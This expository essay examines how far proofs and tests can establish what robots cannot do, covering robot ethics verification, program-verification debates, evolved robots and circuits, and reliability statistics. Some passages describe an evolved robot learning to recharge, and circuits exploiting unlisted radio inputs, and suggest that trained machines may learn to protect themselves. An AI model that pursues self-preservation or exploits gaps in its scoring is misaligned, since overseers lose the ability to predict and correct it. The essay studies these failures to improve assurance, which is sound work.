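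Someone who knew this much about the design could have predicted the dithering. Winfield and colleagues had deliberately set up a balanced dilemma, and they found it surprising how often robot A succeeded. They attributed the successes to noise. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes predicted danger for one proxy human slightly before the other, and robot A went to that one. It could then save the other too if there was time.

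The success rate would have been much harder to predict than the dithering, because it depends on how accurately people placed the robots and how close to simultaneously they started them, which the program doesn't specify. A team that did both more precisely might have recorded fewer rescues from the same robot. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2, but they left it out because they thought such a rule should be decided on ethical grounds rather than by engineers.

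The failures do not contradict the proof about the engine. If every available action is predicted to leave some human in the hole, the proved property permits any of them. The property also applies to each choice separately, so a robot can make a series of choices that each satisfy the rule and still save nobody. But the 33 runs all began from nearly the same arrangement, so they could have produced only a small fraction of the 65,536 combinations in the search. We can learn little from them about what the engine would choose in other situations, for example if every action were predicted to put the robot itself in the hole.

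### Tying the proof to the program

By 2019 some of the same researchers had learned a practical lesson from the mismatch. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues wrote in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that it is difficult to extract an accurate model of decision-making code that is tightly embedded in a larger Python program. They therefore put a new robot's ethical rules in a separate module, written in a restricted style of Python that software could translate automatically for AJPF.

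They ran the module on a NAO, a small humanoid robot, with another NAO as the proxy human and two objects in the arena, one of them labelled dangerous. The robot avoided the dangerous object when it had no orders but walked to it when ordered to. It also stopped following an order so that it could keep the proxy human from reaching the dangerous object.

Bremner and colleagues proved three properties modelled on Asimov's laws. One was that the robot never selects an option that puts the human in significant danger when an alternative would leave the human safer. With two options, the search covered 1,192 states and each proof took less than a minute. With three options, they stopped the search unfinished after a week.

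They also tried to prove that the robot always selects something, and AJPF quickly found a counterexample. The search allowed every possible result of comparing two options, including cycles in which option 1 beats option 2, option 2 beats option 3, and option 3 beats option 1. No option is then best, so the robot selects nothing. Real distances can't form such a cycle, so the counterexample could not occur in practice. Bremner and colleagues added assumptions that ruled it out, which also made the search small enough to finish. Even so, it covered 1,708,076 states, more than 1,400 times as many as with two options, and each proof took about three days.

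In the rescue trials, the robot had five options: the two objects and three points where it could intercept the human. Bremner and colleagues considered it sufficient to check three. The result plausibly extends to five because the robot finds the best option by comparing them in pairs, but that relies on an argument made outside the search.

The trials also revealed a problem that no search of the decision module could have found. The simulation's estimates of the robots' walking times were wrong, so the robot reached the human from the side instead of waiting in the human's path. It still prevented the harm because it kept replanning. When Bremner and colleagues turned on a rule favouring points where the robot would have longer to wait, it met the human on the path.

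### Using each method to correct the others

A disagreement between a proof and an experiment can be useful if someone finds its cause. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) made this their method in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*. Their robot, BERT 2, hands an object to a person and should let go only when its sensors show that the person is looking, has a hand in the right place and is pulling on the object.

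The first PRISM model gave a success rate of almost exactly 100 per cent. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 80 of 100 attempts, often failing because it dropped the object, which the model didn't allow for. Ten volunteers then made ten attempts each with the real robot, and 88 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The real robot rarely lost its grip. It failed more often because its sensors missed a gentle pull or the tracking system lost the object.

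Webster and colleagues used these failure rates to correct the simulator, which then gave 87.8 per cent over 500 runs. Putting the measured sensor errors into the PRISM model made almost no difference at first, because the modelled robot could read its sensors again and again until it got the right answer. Once they allowed only one reading per handover, the figure fell to 90.0 per cent. Adding grip failures and a rare software crash brought it to 88.0 per cent, which a short calculation reproduces:

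0.929 (pull detected) × 0.969 (hand located) × 0.98 (grip holds) × 0.998 (no crash) ≈ 0.880

The final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these numbers came from the same 100 attempts that the model was supposed to match. A fresh set of attempts would be a fairer test. Still, the corrections changed the conclusion about the robot, since the original model wrongly indicated that it met a requirement of 95 per cent success.

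Simulation found the crash, which occurred once in 500 runs and never in the trials with people. It was caused by a motion-planning timeout that the robot's code could not handle. The PRISM model could not cover requirements about speed and distance because it represented neither.

The requirement closest to an inability claim is that the robot must not let go if the person isn't ready. The trials with volunteers never tested this, because the volunteers were ready in every attempt. The simulations tested it 53 times without a failure, and the PRISM model gave a probability of 1 that the robot would comply. But none of the three methods rules out a sensor wrongly reporting that the person is ready. The simulations' check relied on the sensors' reports to define "ready". In the model, Webster and colleagues set the rate of such errors to zero because the trials had recorded none, but the trials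 couldn't have recorded any when the volunteers were always ready.

### Verification in 2025 and 2026

The growth from 1,192 states to 1.7 million is an example of a general problem, and *AS2FM* (2025) describes one way around it for robots that run on ROS 2, a widely used software framework. This method, statistical model checking, simulates only enough runs of a model to reach a chosen level of confidence. It can handle larger systems, but without the guarantee that comes from covering every run, so it is better suited to showing that something is rare than that it never happens.

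Researchers who still want the full search have to leave things out of the model. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) models a farm robot that uses machine learning to perceive its surroundings. The model has to be detailed enough for the result to be meaningful and simple enough for the search to finish. Representing a human, a robot and a detection system that act independently in time was also hard in PRISM, because the model runs on a common clock.

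Perception that learns from examples can't be reduced to a short list of rules, but researchers can include its error rate in a model, much as Webster and colleagues did with their sensors. According to the review *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), researchers have done this for mobile robots and for a system that manages drivers' attention in partly automated cars. The review also reports a shift from checking finished controllers to generating them from a formal statement of what they should do. Such a statement can balance battery life against mission time, so the robot would take its battery into account, which robot A does not.

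It matters exactly what a proof establishes. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) uses model-checking results as evidence in structured arguments that a system meets its requirements. One example is a robot that delivers mail to eight offices and has a charging station in a ninth. One requirement is that the robot has at least one path on which it doesn't get stuck, so a robot that got stuck on every other path would still meet it.

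Researchers still often combine a proof with large numbers of trials for newer kinds of machine. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) studies a lunar robot whose planner is a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model. The evaluation compares how much sensing the system does before an irreversible action with a minimum derived from a theorem. It includes 165 runs in a detailed simulator and 254,000 simpler trials, which keep the planning system but replace the rover and simulator with a sampled world. Unlike a real site, a simulator records the true state of everything, so the researchers can count each irreversible action that the robot took when a necessary condition was false, even if nothing went wrong.

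Other work continues checking after the machine is in use. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) combines the two methods in its title for a controller in Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars. Bremner and colleagues had already suggested a similar monitor, which would check the working robot and react if any assumption that made their three-option search possible turned out to be false, since the proof would no longer apply.

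## When do predictions from a design fail?

When a machine does something its design seemed to rule out, either the reasoning contained an error or one of the three premises (completeness, fidelity or environment) was false. Careful people have made all of these mistakes, but a mistake doesn't affect every claim equally. One that invalidates "this robot will never enter the hole" may not affect "this robot will never look for a charger".

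### The argument over program verification

Computer scientists have argued about the fidelity premise for decades, mostly over ordinary programs. *Program verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. C. A. R. Hoare, one of the field's founders, called programming an exact science because he held that people could in principle deduce every consequence of running a program from its text.

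Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, argued that no proof could do this, even in theory. Fetzer, a philosopher, separated an algorithm, which is a method of calculation considered apart from any machine, from a program, which makes a physical computer do things. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Deduction gives certainty only about abstract things, such as algorithms.
2. A running program is part of a physical system. People can learn what a physical system will do only from experience, which never gives certainty.
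3. So no proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

Suppose someone proves that the hole-avoiding robot's program always commands a turn when the sensor reading passes a certain value. The proof covers only the commands, not a memory chip that has lost a bit or a frayed wire to the left motor.

The article angered many researchers. Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven colleagues (1989) called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in their letter *Editorial Process Verification*. They wrote that Fetzer had invented the goal of an absolute guarantee and ignored a large body of work verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer replied in print that those are physical systems too, so proofs about them face the same gap. He also denied having called verification useless, and said he objected to people who pursued it in the belief that it could guarantee performance.

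Whether anybody had claimed such a guarantee depended partly on how people quoted Hoare. The logician Jon Barwise reviewed the dispute for mathematicians in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), where he quoted Hoare's sentence without the words "in any given environment". The mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to correct the omission. Hoare's claim looks more modest with those words, because it takes the program's surroundings as given. Barwise replied that the sentence was still ambiguous, since "environment" can mean the real surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

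The more useful replies accepted that computers are physical but disputed how much follows from that. Barwise reports that Bevier, Smith and Young argued that the gap becomes very small if the analyst describes the machine in enough detail, down to its logic gates. A physical AND gate, which should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1, doesn't always match the mathematical function of that name, but it comes very close. Anyone who rejected mathematical models of computers because of that gap would have to reject them for everything else in the physical world. Dobson and Randell took a middle position, holding that "this program will execute correctly" is a hypothesis that people can falsify but never prove, and that a proof rules out only certain kinds of error.

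Barwise blamed the Fallacy of Identification, his name for treating a mathematical model as if it were the thing it models. He thought models of computers were better than most, because people built the computers and know how they work. He worried more about the settings where people use them. A program can compute exactly what its specification requires and still be wrong for its setting, and its users are much harder to model than the machine.

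Fetzer seems right about the logic, which is why the argument about the robot's battery needed a fidelity premise. But his argument applies equally to bridges and to testing itself, since a hundred successful tests don't guarantee that the next will succeed, so it gives no reason to prefer tests to proofs. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, concludes that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification lets engineers abandon testing altogether.

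Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a counterexample to the claim that certainty is never available. The example is a specification that is logically equivalent to "true", so it holds whatever happens. Every real program on every real computer meets it, and the proof takes one step, because the specification rules nothing out. A claim that a machine can't do something always rules something out, so it can't be certain in this way.

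The blogger egdaylight, who defends Fetzer, complains that verification researchers still write "program" when they mean a mathematical model of one. *Program and Code* tries to clear up this confusion by reserving "code" for what a computer executes and "program" for the mathematical object. It adds that even a program in this sense has an application context, often unstated, that limits what its meaning covers.

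The reliability of an inability claim depends partly on what kind of fault would make it false. One dead sensor is enough to send the hole-avoiding robot into the hole. To make the robot seek a charger, a fault would have to produce the right turns in the right order wherever the charger stood, which random damage is very unlikely to do. A different program could do it easily, so the battery prediction is most likely to fail on fidelity because somebody has loaded a newer version with a charging routine. Fetzer mentioned the harder case of missiles that reprogram themselves on the way to their targets, where a proof about the program at launch doesn't cover the program running on arrival.

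### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had attacked verification on different grounds nine years earlier, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof because others read, retell, generalise and use it, and find the mistakes along the way. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. More recently, American and Japanese topologists reached contradictory results. They exchanged proofs, but neither group could find the other's error.

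De Millo and colleagues argued that proofs about programs don't get this treatment because they are long, shallow and extremely dull. The proof for even a small program can take dozens of pages, and if nobody reads it, nobody will catch its mistakes. They predicted that no one would ever verify a system large enough for real work, and that an automatic verifier, if anyone managed to build one, would always return "NOT VERIFIED".

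Readers disagreed at the time about the value of proving programs correct. One with ten years' experience of statistical and econometric software wrote in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that a proof of correctness would never once have been useful. The same letter distinguishes bugs in a program from errors in its specification, and a proof that the program meets its specification can't reveal errors in the specification. A later note on another *Letter to the Editor* from that issue accuses De Millo and colleagues of offering a choice between ignoring verification and believing in it naively, though it admits there were plenty of naive believers.

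The prediction turned out to be wrong. Paulson describes seL4, an operating-system kernel, as fully verified in all its functions. A kernel is the core program that controls what everything else on a computer may do. Dullness matters less when a computer does the checking. For example, nobody had to read through the 1.7 million states in the search of the NAO robot's ethical rules.

Some of their other objections have held up better. One is that a program is formal but the need it serves is not, so someone has to translate the need into formal terms, and no proof covers that informal step. For example, "The robot must not hurt anyone" has to become a statement about positions and speeds before a computer can check it. The grid model of the hole experiment needed several such steps, and one of them let the robot cross the arena in a single move.

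De Millo and colleagues also noted that agreement between a program and its specification is meaningful only if people wrote the two independently. When a program fails, its developers often change the specification to match it. If an analyst writes down a robot's limits by reading its code, then proves that the code keeps the robot within them, the proof is mostly a check of the analyst's own reading of the code.

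De Millo and colleagues also feared that people would remove precautions once they believed a proof. They quoted the designers of Euclid, a programming language made for verification, who had made no special provision for handling errors because they expected every program to have a proof. De Millo and colleagues called this the Titanic effect, meaning that the more firmly designers believe a system can't fail, the worse the failure is when it comes. The same could happen with an inability claim, since a team that is sure a robot will never leave its room may not lock the door.

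### Where the bugs are in verified software

Paulson asked Gerwin Klein how his team tested seL4, given that they had a proof. Klein's answer was essentially a list of what the proof does not cover.

| What they still test | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|
| Code that the proof takes as an assumption | Whether the assumption is true |
| Configurations of the kernel that nobody has verified | Whether users are running a version that the proof covers |
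| Verified code, to see whether its interface is what its designers meant | Whether the specification asked for the right thing |
| Verified code, for speed and timing | Properties that the specification doesn't mention |
| The kernel together with other libraries and frameworks | Whether it works with the software around it |

The third row is the informal step again. A test can help here, because a programmer who tries to use the interface will soon find out whether it does what they expected.

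Klein also told Paulson about a study of C compilers. A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into instructions that a processor runs. Someone analysing a robot usually reads the C version. If the compiler has a bug, the translated program could skip the check for a hole even though the C version includes that check. The developers of the CompCert compiler tried to prevent such bugs by proving that its translation preserves a program's meaning. The study found bugs in CompCert too, in parts that the proof did not cover. Paulson concludes that people don't find bugs in verified code.

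That is a strong conclusion to draw from one kernel and one second-hand report about a compiler. It is also narrower than it may sound. Code that has been proved to meet its specification can break it only if an assumption is false or the proof is faulty, so it isn't surprising that the bugs are elsewhere. People who depend on a system are affected by all its bugs, including those in the unverified code that connects the verified part to everything else.

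Still, the compiler bugs were mistakes in code that nobody had proved anything about, and had little to do with the gap between mathematical proofs and physical machines that Fetzer emphasised. The parts of a system that a proof doesn't cover are therefore a better place to start looking for faults than the physics of the chip.

### A robot that nobody rewarded for recharging

An analyst can also be wrong about a machine that works perfectly. If its makers didn't reward a behaviour, the analyst may wrongly conclude that the machine won't do it. *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (Floreano and Mondada, 1996) describes a robot that recharged itself even though its makers' reward didn't mention recharging.

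Their robot was a Khepera, a round two-wheeled machine 55 millimetres across. They put it in a walled arena of 40 by 45 centimetres with a small tower of lamps in one corner. A black patch of floor under the tower served as the charger. To save time, they simulated a battery that lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, and refilled instantly whenever the robot passed over the patch. They estimated that with the real battery, the experiment would have taken about six years instead of ten days.

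A small neural network drove the robot's wheels, and nobody programmed its behaviour. Floreano and Mondada started with 100 random sets of connection strengths and let each control the robot in turn. They made more copies of the higher-scoring sets for the next generation, with some mixing and random changes, and ran the process for 240 generations.

At each step the robot scored

Φ = *V*(1 − *i*)

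where *V* is the average speed of the wheels and *i* is the reading of whichever proximity sensor is most active, both between 0 and 1. The formula rewards moving fast and keeping away from walls. It doesn't mention the battery, the charger or the light, and the robot earned nothing while it was on the black patch. As Floreano and Mondada noted, a robot could do reasonably well by spinning on the spot in the middle of the arena.

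Yet the best robot of the last generation kept going back to the charger. It typically returned with about a tenth of its charge left, enough for about five more steps, and left again almost at once. In the clearest test, the robot started from four places equally far from the charger, first with a full battery and then with a nearly empty one. It avoided the charger when its battery was full and went straight there when it was nearly empty.

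The explanation is in how they added up the score. A robot's total was

*F* = (1/150) × the sum of Φ over every step it lived

and they ended each life after 150 steps at most. A robot that never recharged lived for 50 steps, and since Φ can't exceed 1, its total could never be more than 50/150, or one third. Take a robot that averages 0.6 per step. Without recharging, it ends with 0.6 × 50/150 = 0.2. If it recharges in time, lives all 150 steps and spends six of them on the patch scoring nothing, it ends with 0.6 × 144/150 ≈ 0.58.

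The denominator of 150 makes a large difference. If Floreano and Mondada had divided by the number of steps each robot lived, the robot that never recharged would have scored 0.6 and the one that did would have scored slightly less. Selection would then not have favoured recharging, even with the same formula for Φ.

Recharging was also possible because the network had the sensor data it needed. Its 12 inputs came from eight proximity sensors, two ambient light sensors, one floor brightness sensor, and one battery level sensor. The light marked the direction of the charger, and the battery level indicated when to go there.

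Floreano and Mondada set up the experiment because they suspected that a robot might discover the charger without any explicit reward for it. An analyst who considered the inputs, the length of life and the divisor would have had good reason to suspect the same, but would have been less able to say whether the robot would succeed. A second evolutionary run from different starting values also worked, in only 150 generations. But when Floreano and Mondada put small obstacles in the arena from the beginning, the robots did not learn to reach the charger regularly, and adding the obstacles later helped only a little.

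A workstation calculated the score Φ to decide which networks to copy, but Φ was never part of the finished robot. Robot A, by contrast, uses its danger scores to choose every move. The evolved robot's real design specification is its network, which consists of 102 numbers: 60 connections from the inputs to five internal units, 25 among those units, 10 to the motors, and 7 thresholds. These numbers would fit on one page, but a reader can learn little from them, and the problem is far worse with large trained neural networks.

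Even measurements inside this small network could mislead. The activity of one of the five internal units stayed low until the battery was nearly empty, then rose until the robot reached the charger. But when Floreano and Mondada held the robot at fixed positions and took single readings of the same unit, the values were very similar whether the battery was full or low. Someone who had only those readings would probably have concluded that the battery level didn't affect the unit.

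A missing goal is weaker evidence that a machine can't do something than a missing input is. A machine can't respond to information that doesn't reach it in any form. But it can develop a behaviour its makers never set as a goal if that behaviour helps it meet a goal they did set. For example, lasting longer helps with almost any score that accumulates, so a machine trained on such a score may learn to protect itself.

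The words "in any form" matter because a robot can track its battery charge without a battery sensor. Suppose Floreano and Mondada had disconnected the sensor. The network had feedback connections that gave it some memory, so evolution might still have produced a robot that kept time and returned to the charger every 40 steps or so. The simulated battery lost the same amount at every step, so the time since the last recharge would have been as good as a battery reading. Robot A can't keep time this way because its controller has no memory.

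### An aerial that nobody fitted

An analyst's list of inputs will omit anything the analyst doesn't realize can act as one. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell (2002) report an experiment in which a circuit acquired an input that its makers hadn't thought of.

Layzell was trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. His target was 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor and a resistor, but his evolved circuits could use only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them. A computer tested each arrangement on the real board and scored the output. Oscillation was very unlikely to appear by chance, so Layzell also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the process started.

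Ten of the twenty runs produced a working oscillator. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and changed frequency rapidly. Instead of oscillating, these circuits were picking up radio signals from computers in the laboratory and amplifying them. The scoring program sampled each circuit for only two milliseconds, and the signals stayed steady enough over that time to score well.

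A radio receiver needs an aerial, but none of the parts was one. The circuits used the copper tracks printed on the board as one, connecting them to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. This made the circuits so sensitive that if someone brought a hand near one, its output voltage rose and stayed up until they moved away or earthed themselves.

An engineer with a complete and accurate parts list could still have wrongly predicted that the circuit had no way to receive a signal from the computer beside it. The list would have described the tracks only as connections between components, leaving out their other physical properties. So a complete parts list doesn't by itself satisfy the completeness premise. A similar omission explains why the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 was far more powerful than its designers had calculated.

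Bird and Layzell list other hidden influences from the same line of work. Some circuits stopped working when the experimenters unplugged the oscilloscope observing them, because current had been leaking to earth through it. Some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite good power supplies and filtering. They worked again, with the iron on or off, only after the computer set their switches again in the original order. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed a typical circuit's frequency by up to 30 per cent.

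The simulated circuits failed to oscillate even though the simulation included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected to find in the physical circuit.

These are extreme cases, because nobody had constrained the design. Conventional engineers keep components within fixed operating ranges and insulate parts of a system from one another so that side effects stay small. Robot A's designers chose its inputs and wrote its rules by hand, without a search process that tried thousands of variations and kept those that happened to exploit a stray signal. The completeness premise is more doubtful when search or selection has shaped the machine, because that process can find and keep effects that no designer listed.

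### Robots built for an ideal world

Predictions from a design can fail when the builders are more or less right about the machine but wrong about the world it has to work in. Martin's *Ideal and Real Systems* describes this happening in a university course he helped to organise, where teams of students built robots for a contest. The students repeatedly made robots that worked only in a tidier world than the one they had to compete in.

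In one year's robot contest, the robots collected balls on a sloping table and carried them to the opponent's side. Many used light sensors, which relied on the room's lighting, to tell which side of the table they were on. The organisers had warned everyone to shield the sensors or adjust for the light, but had not given them an easy way to practise under different lighting. On the night of the contest there were bright camera lights, and several otherwise good robots became unreliable.

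Another problem is closer to a claim that a machine can't do something. Students detected when a robot was stuck by measuring the current in its motors, since a motor that can't turn draws more. They programmed the robot to back away if the reading went above a fixed value. An analyst with the program could have said that such a robot would never retreat from the balls unless something blocked it. But driving uphill also made the motors draw more current, and the reading went up as the battery ran down. In the contest, one robot repeatedly drove towards the balls, stopped and backed off with nothing in its way.

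The program ran exactly as written. A high reading meant "stuck" when the floor was level and the battery was fresh, and the programmers had taken both conditions for granted. Barwise likewise observed that many bugs in programs in general use come from situations nobody anticipated rather than from programming errors.

Batteries also caused trouble with turning. Many students programmed a turn by running the motors for a fixed time, which they had found by trial. As the battery weakened, the robot turned less in that time. Most students noticed only when they put in a fresh battery and the program no longer worked, often days or hours before the contest. They then adjusted the timings with fully charged batteries, so the robots still depended on the charge but would have the right charge at the contest. If the battery counts as part of the robot, one could call this a failure of completeness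 instead, but it doesn't matter much which list includes the battery as long as one of them does.

Martin also describes an arithmetical mistake. Students wrote programs as a series of steps and assumed that if each step was reliable, the series would be too. With six independent steps that each work 90 per cent of the time, the whole series works only

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

or 53 per cent of the time. They tended not to notice in practice, because they gave the robot a gentle push whenever it went slightly wrong.

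The calculation requires the steps to be independent. If a weak battery causes all the failures, they tend to occur together, and the success rate for the series could be as high as 90 per cent. If the failures never overlap, it is only 40 per cent. The lower limit is useful for claims that a machine can't do something, because it applies however the doubts are related. An analyst who is 95 per cent sure of each of the three premises can be at least 85 per cent sure that all of them are true, because the chance that at least one is false is at most 15 per cent.

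Martin's evidence comes from beginners and is mostly about robots that failed to do what their builders wanted. Professional engineers would have avoided some of these mistakes. But the experienced organisers also misjudged the lighting, and they realised only afterwards that the choice of gears made some robots much more sensitive to the battery than others.

### Checking an inability claim

Someone who claims that a robot will not do a certain thing should first check that they analysed the program it is running. Comparing checksums, which are short numbers computed from an entire file, will show whether the loaded program is the one they read, and they need to repeat the comparison after every update. If they analysed the source code, they are also assuming that the compiler translated it correctly. If they rely on a proof, they should ask for a list of its assumptions and test those first.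 It also helps to write down the prohibited behaviour before reading the program, so that the program doesn't shape the definition. If the machine can rewrite its own program, the claim must cover every program it could end up with, or a safeguard must prevent the rewriting.

When designers say "we never rewarded it for that", the analyst should ask whether the behaviour would have helped with anything they did reward. For an evolved or trained machine, the analyst should trace the inputs, including indirect ones such as elapsed time, and then repeat Floreano and Mondada's comparison, changing only the battery level. If the machine acts differently, the claim that the battery can't affect its choices is wrong. If it acts the same, that is some evidence for the claim, but only for the situations tested.

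The analyst can look for missing influences by changing things that supposedly don't matter. They can unplug the measuring equipment, swap in an identical part, switch off the computer on the next desk or take the machine to another building. Layzell's circuits would have failed most of these checks. Since nobody can try everything, it is often better to block outside influences than to test for more of them. A well-made metal enclosure keeps out most radio signals, whichever part of the circuit might have picked them up. The analyst then has to check only that the enclosure is sound and that nothing gets in along the cables.

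The claim should give measurable ranges for the environmental conditions it assumes, such as battery voltage, light level and steepest slope. The machine can then check some of them while it runs. The robot that won the sloping-table contest did something similar. With ten seconds left, it checked which side of the table it was on and drove across if it was still on its own side. It won some rounds this way after its main plan had failed. A robot with a safety limit could similarly stop whenever a reading went outside the range that the analysis assumed, as long as stopping is itself safe. Stopping halfway across a road because the light is too bright, for example, would create a new danger.

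## How much can testing establish?

A single test run can prove that a robot is able to knock someone over. Even a thousand runs in which nobody falls can't rule it out, because the next run may differ from all of them in some way that matters. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software in *Notes on Structured Programming*, where he wrote that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their ...".

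According to *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, Dijkstra acknowledged in the same essay that testing does show the absence of bugs when a program has a finite set of inputs and somebody tries them all. The search through all 65,536 combinations of predicted outcomes for robot A's consequence engine was close to such a test. But nobody can try every input to a whole robot, because it also has to cope with every possible floor, battery and passer-by.

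A harm seen in a test proves only that this particular robot could cause it in the state it was in that day. If a mechanic then finds a broken wire, nobody yet knows whether an undamaged robot of the same design would cause it too.

### What a run of successes is worth

Runs without a failure can't show that failure is impossible, but they are evidence that it is rare. Suppose a robot has the same chance *p* of failing on every run, and no run affects any other. Its chance of getting through one run is 1 − *p*, so its chance of getting through *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which a perfect record would be a 5 per cent fluke, we solve

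(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

and since ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small,

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a robot completes all *n* runs without failing, statisticians say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is no more than 3/*n*. They mean that a robot with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of completing every run. The probability that this robot's failure rate is that low also depends on what we knew about it before the test, so it may not be 95 per cent.

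Many of the 33 runs in Robot A's trial with two proxy humans failed. Even if all 33 had succeeded, the bound on its failure rate would have been about 9 per cent, and a robot that failed that often would fail about six times a week if used ten times a day. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the bound falls to 0.1 per cent, or one failure every hundred days at ten uses a day. One failure among the 3,000 runs would raise it to about 0.16 per cent. Halving the bound always takes twice as many runs, so no number of runs brings it to zero.

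The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose a team does its 3,000 runs over 30 days, 100 a day, and the robot fails only in a certain kind of light, which lasts all day when it occurs. The runs on any one day then succeed or fail together, so the team effectively has only 30 independent trials. It can conclude only that the robot would fail on no more than about 10 per cent of days.

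The test conditions must also resemble the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to measure the difference between two environments well enough to convert a failure rate from one to the other. A robot's 3,000 successes in a laboratory therefore don't establish its failure rate in a hospital.

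### One failure in a billion hours

The same formula works for running time. A machine that runs for *T* hours without failing has a failure rate of at most 3/*T* per hour, with 95 per cent confidence. That bound is good enough for many purposes but not for the most dangerous equipment. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They thought it unreasonable that the requirement excluded software faults when engineers had to put numbers on every other risk.

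Even at a rate of one such failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one. Each aircraft also has many systems that could cause such a failure. Supporting that rate by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single machine.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) used a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. They calculated how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure in a system that only just met it.

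| Copies running at once | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies. Testers would also need to see more than one failure to estimate the failure rate well.

If a program becomes more reliable with each bug fixed, engineers could extend that trend to predict the final version's reliability with less testing, but finding the bugs could itself take too long. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

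The wait is so long because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Any fix may also introduce a new fault, and testing can rule that out only by running the program for a long time again.

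They also worked out that someone with no prior view of a system, after watching it run for *t* hours without a failure, should give it an even chance of lasting another *t* hours. This observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds on a billion more.

Testing can establish much more when testers can supply inputs far faster than the machine would receive them in use. A system that receives one input a month would need only about 16 days of testing at ten inputs a second, by Butler and Finelli's calculation. This doesn't help with flight control, which takes in ten or more inputs every second. Two decades after their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The main doubts then are whether the simulation is accurate and whether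 the method for marking each result right or wrong can be trusted. They also denied the common assumption that they had set a numerical limit for every system.

People can sometimes confirm that a product is very reliable after it has been in use for years. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which were reportedly out of service for no more than three minutes per year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But if a machine is dangerous, gathering this evidence exposes the public to it before anyone has confirmed that it is reliable.

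### Counting miles

Driverless cars are the best-documented case. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles with none, to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
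| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row uses the 3/*n* bound again. Dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. The test in the last row allows for some failures and has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For deaths, that test would take the same hundred cars about 500 years.

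Peter Bishop, of the safety consultancy Adelard, replied on a mailing list that the testers should count crashes instead of deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), he estimated that about a million miles would be enough. Seat belts and air bags stop many crashes from killing anyone, and driverless cars would still have them. Counting crashes is a sensible way to save miles, but it relies on design analysis to show that driverless crashes will be about as deadly as human ones. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, and a car that rarely crashed could still have a high death rate if it failed to brake when it did crash.

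Ten years later there is a lot of evidence, nearly all of it about one company. By the end of June 2026, Alphabet's Waymo had recorded 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's first figure for deaths, but their figure was for miles without any deaths, and Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), the company doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. At the national rate in the table, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over that distance, too few for a useful comparison.

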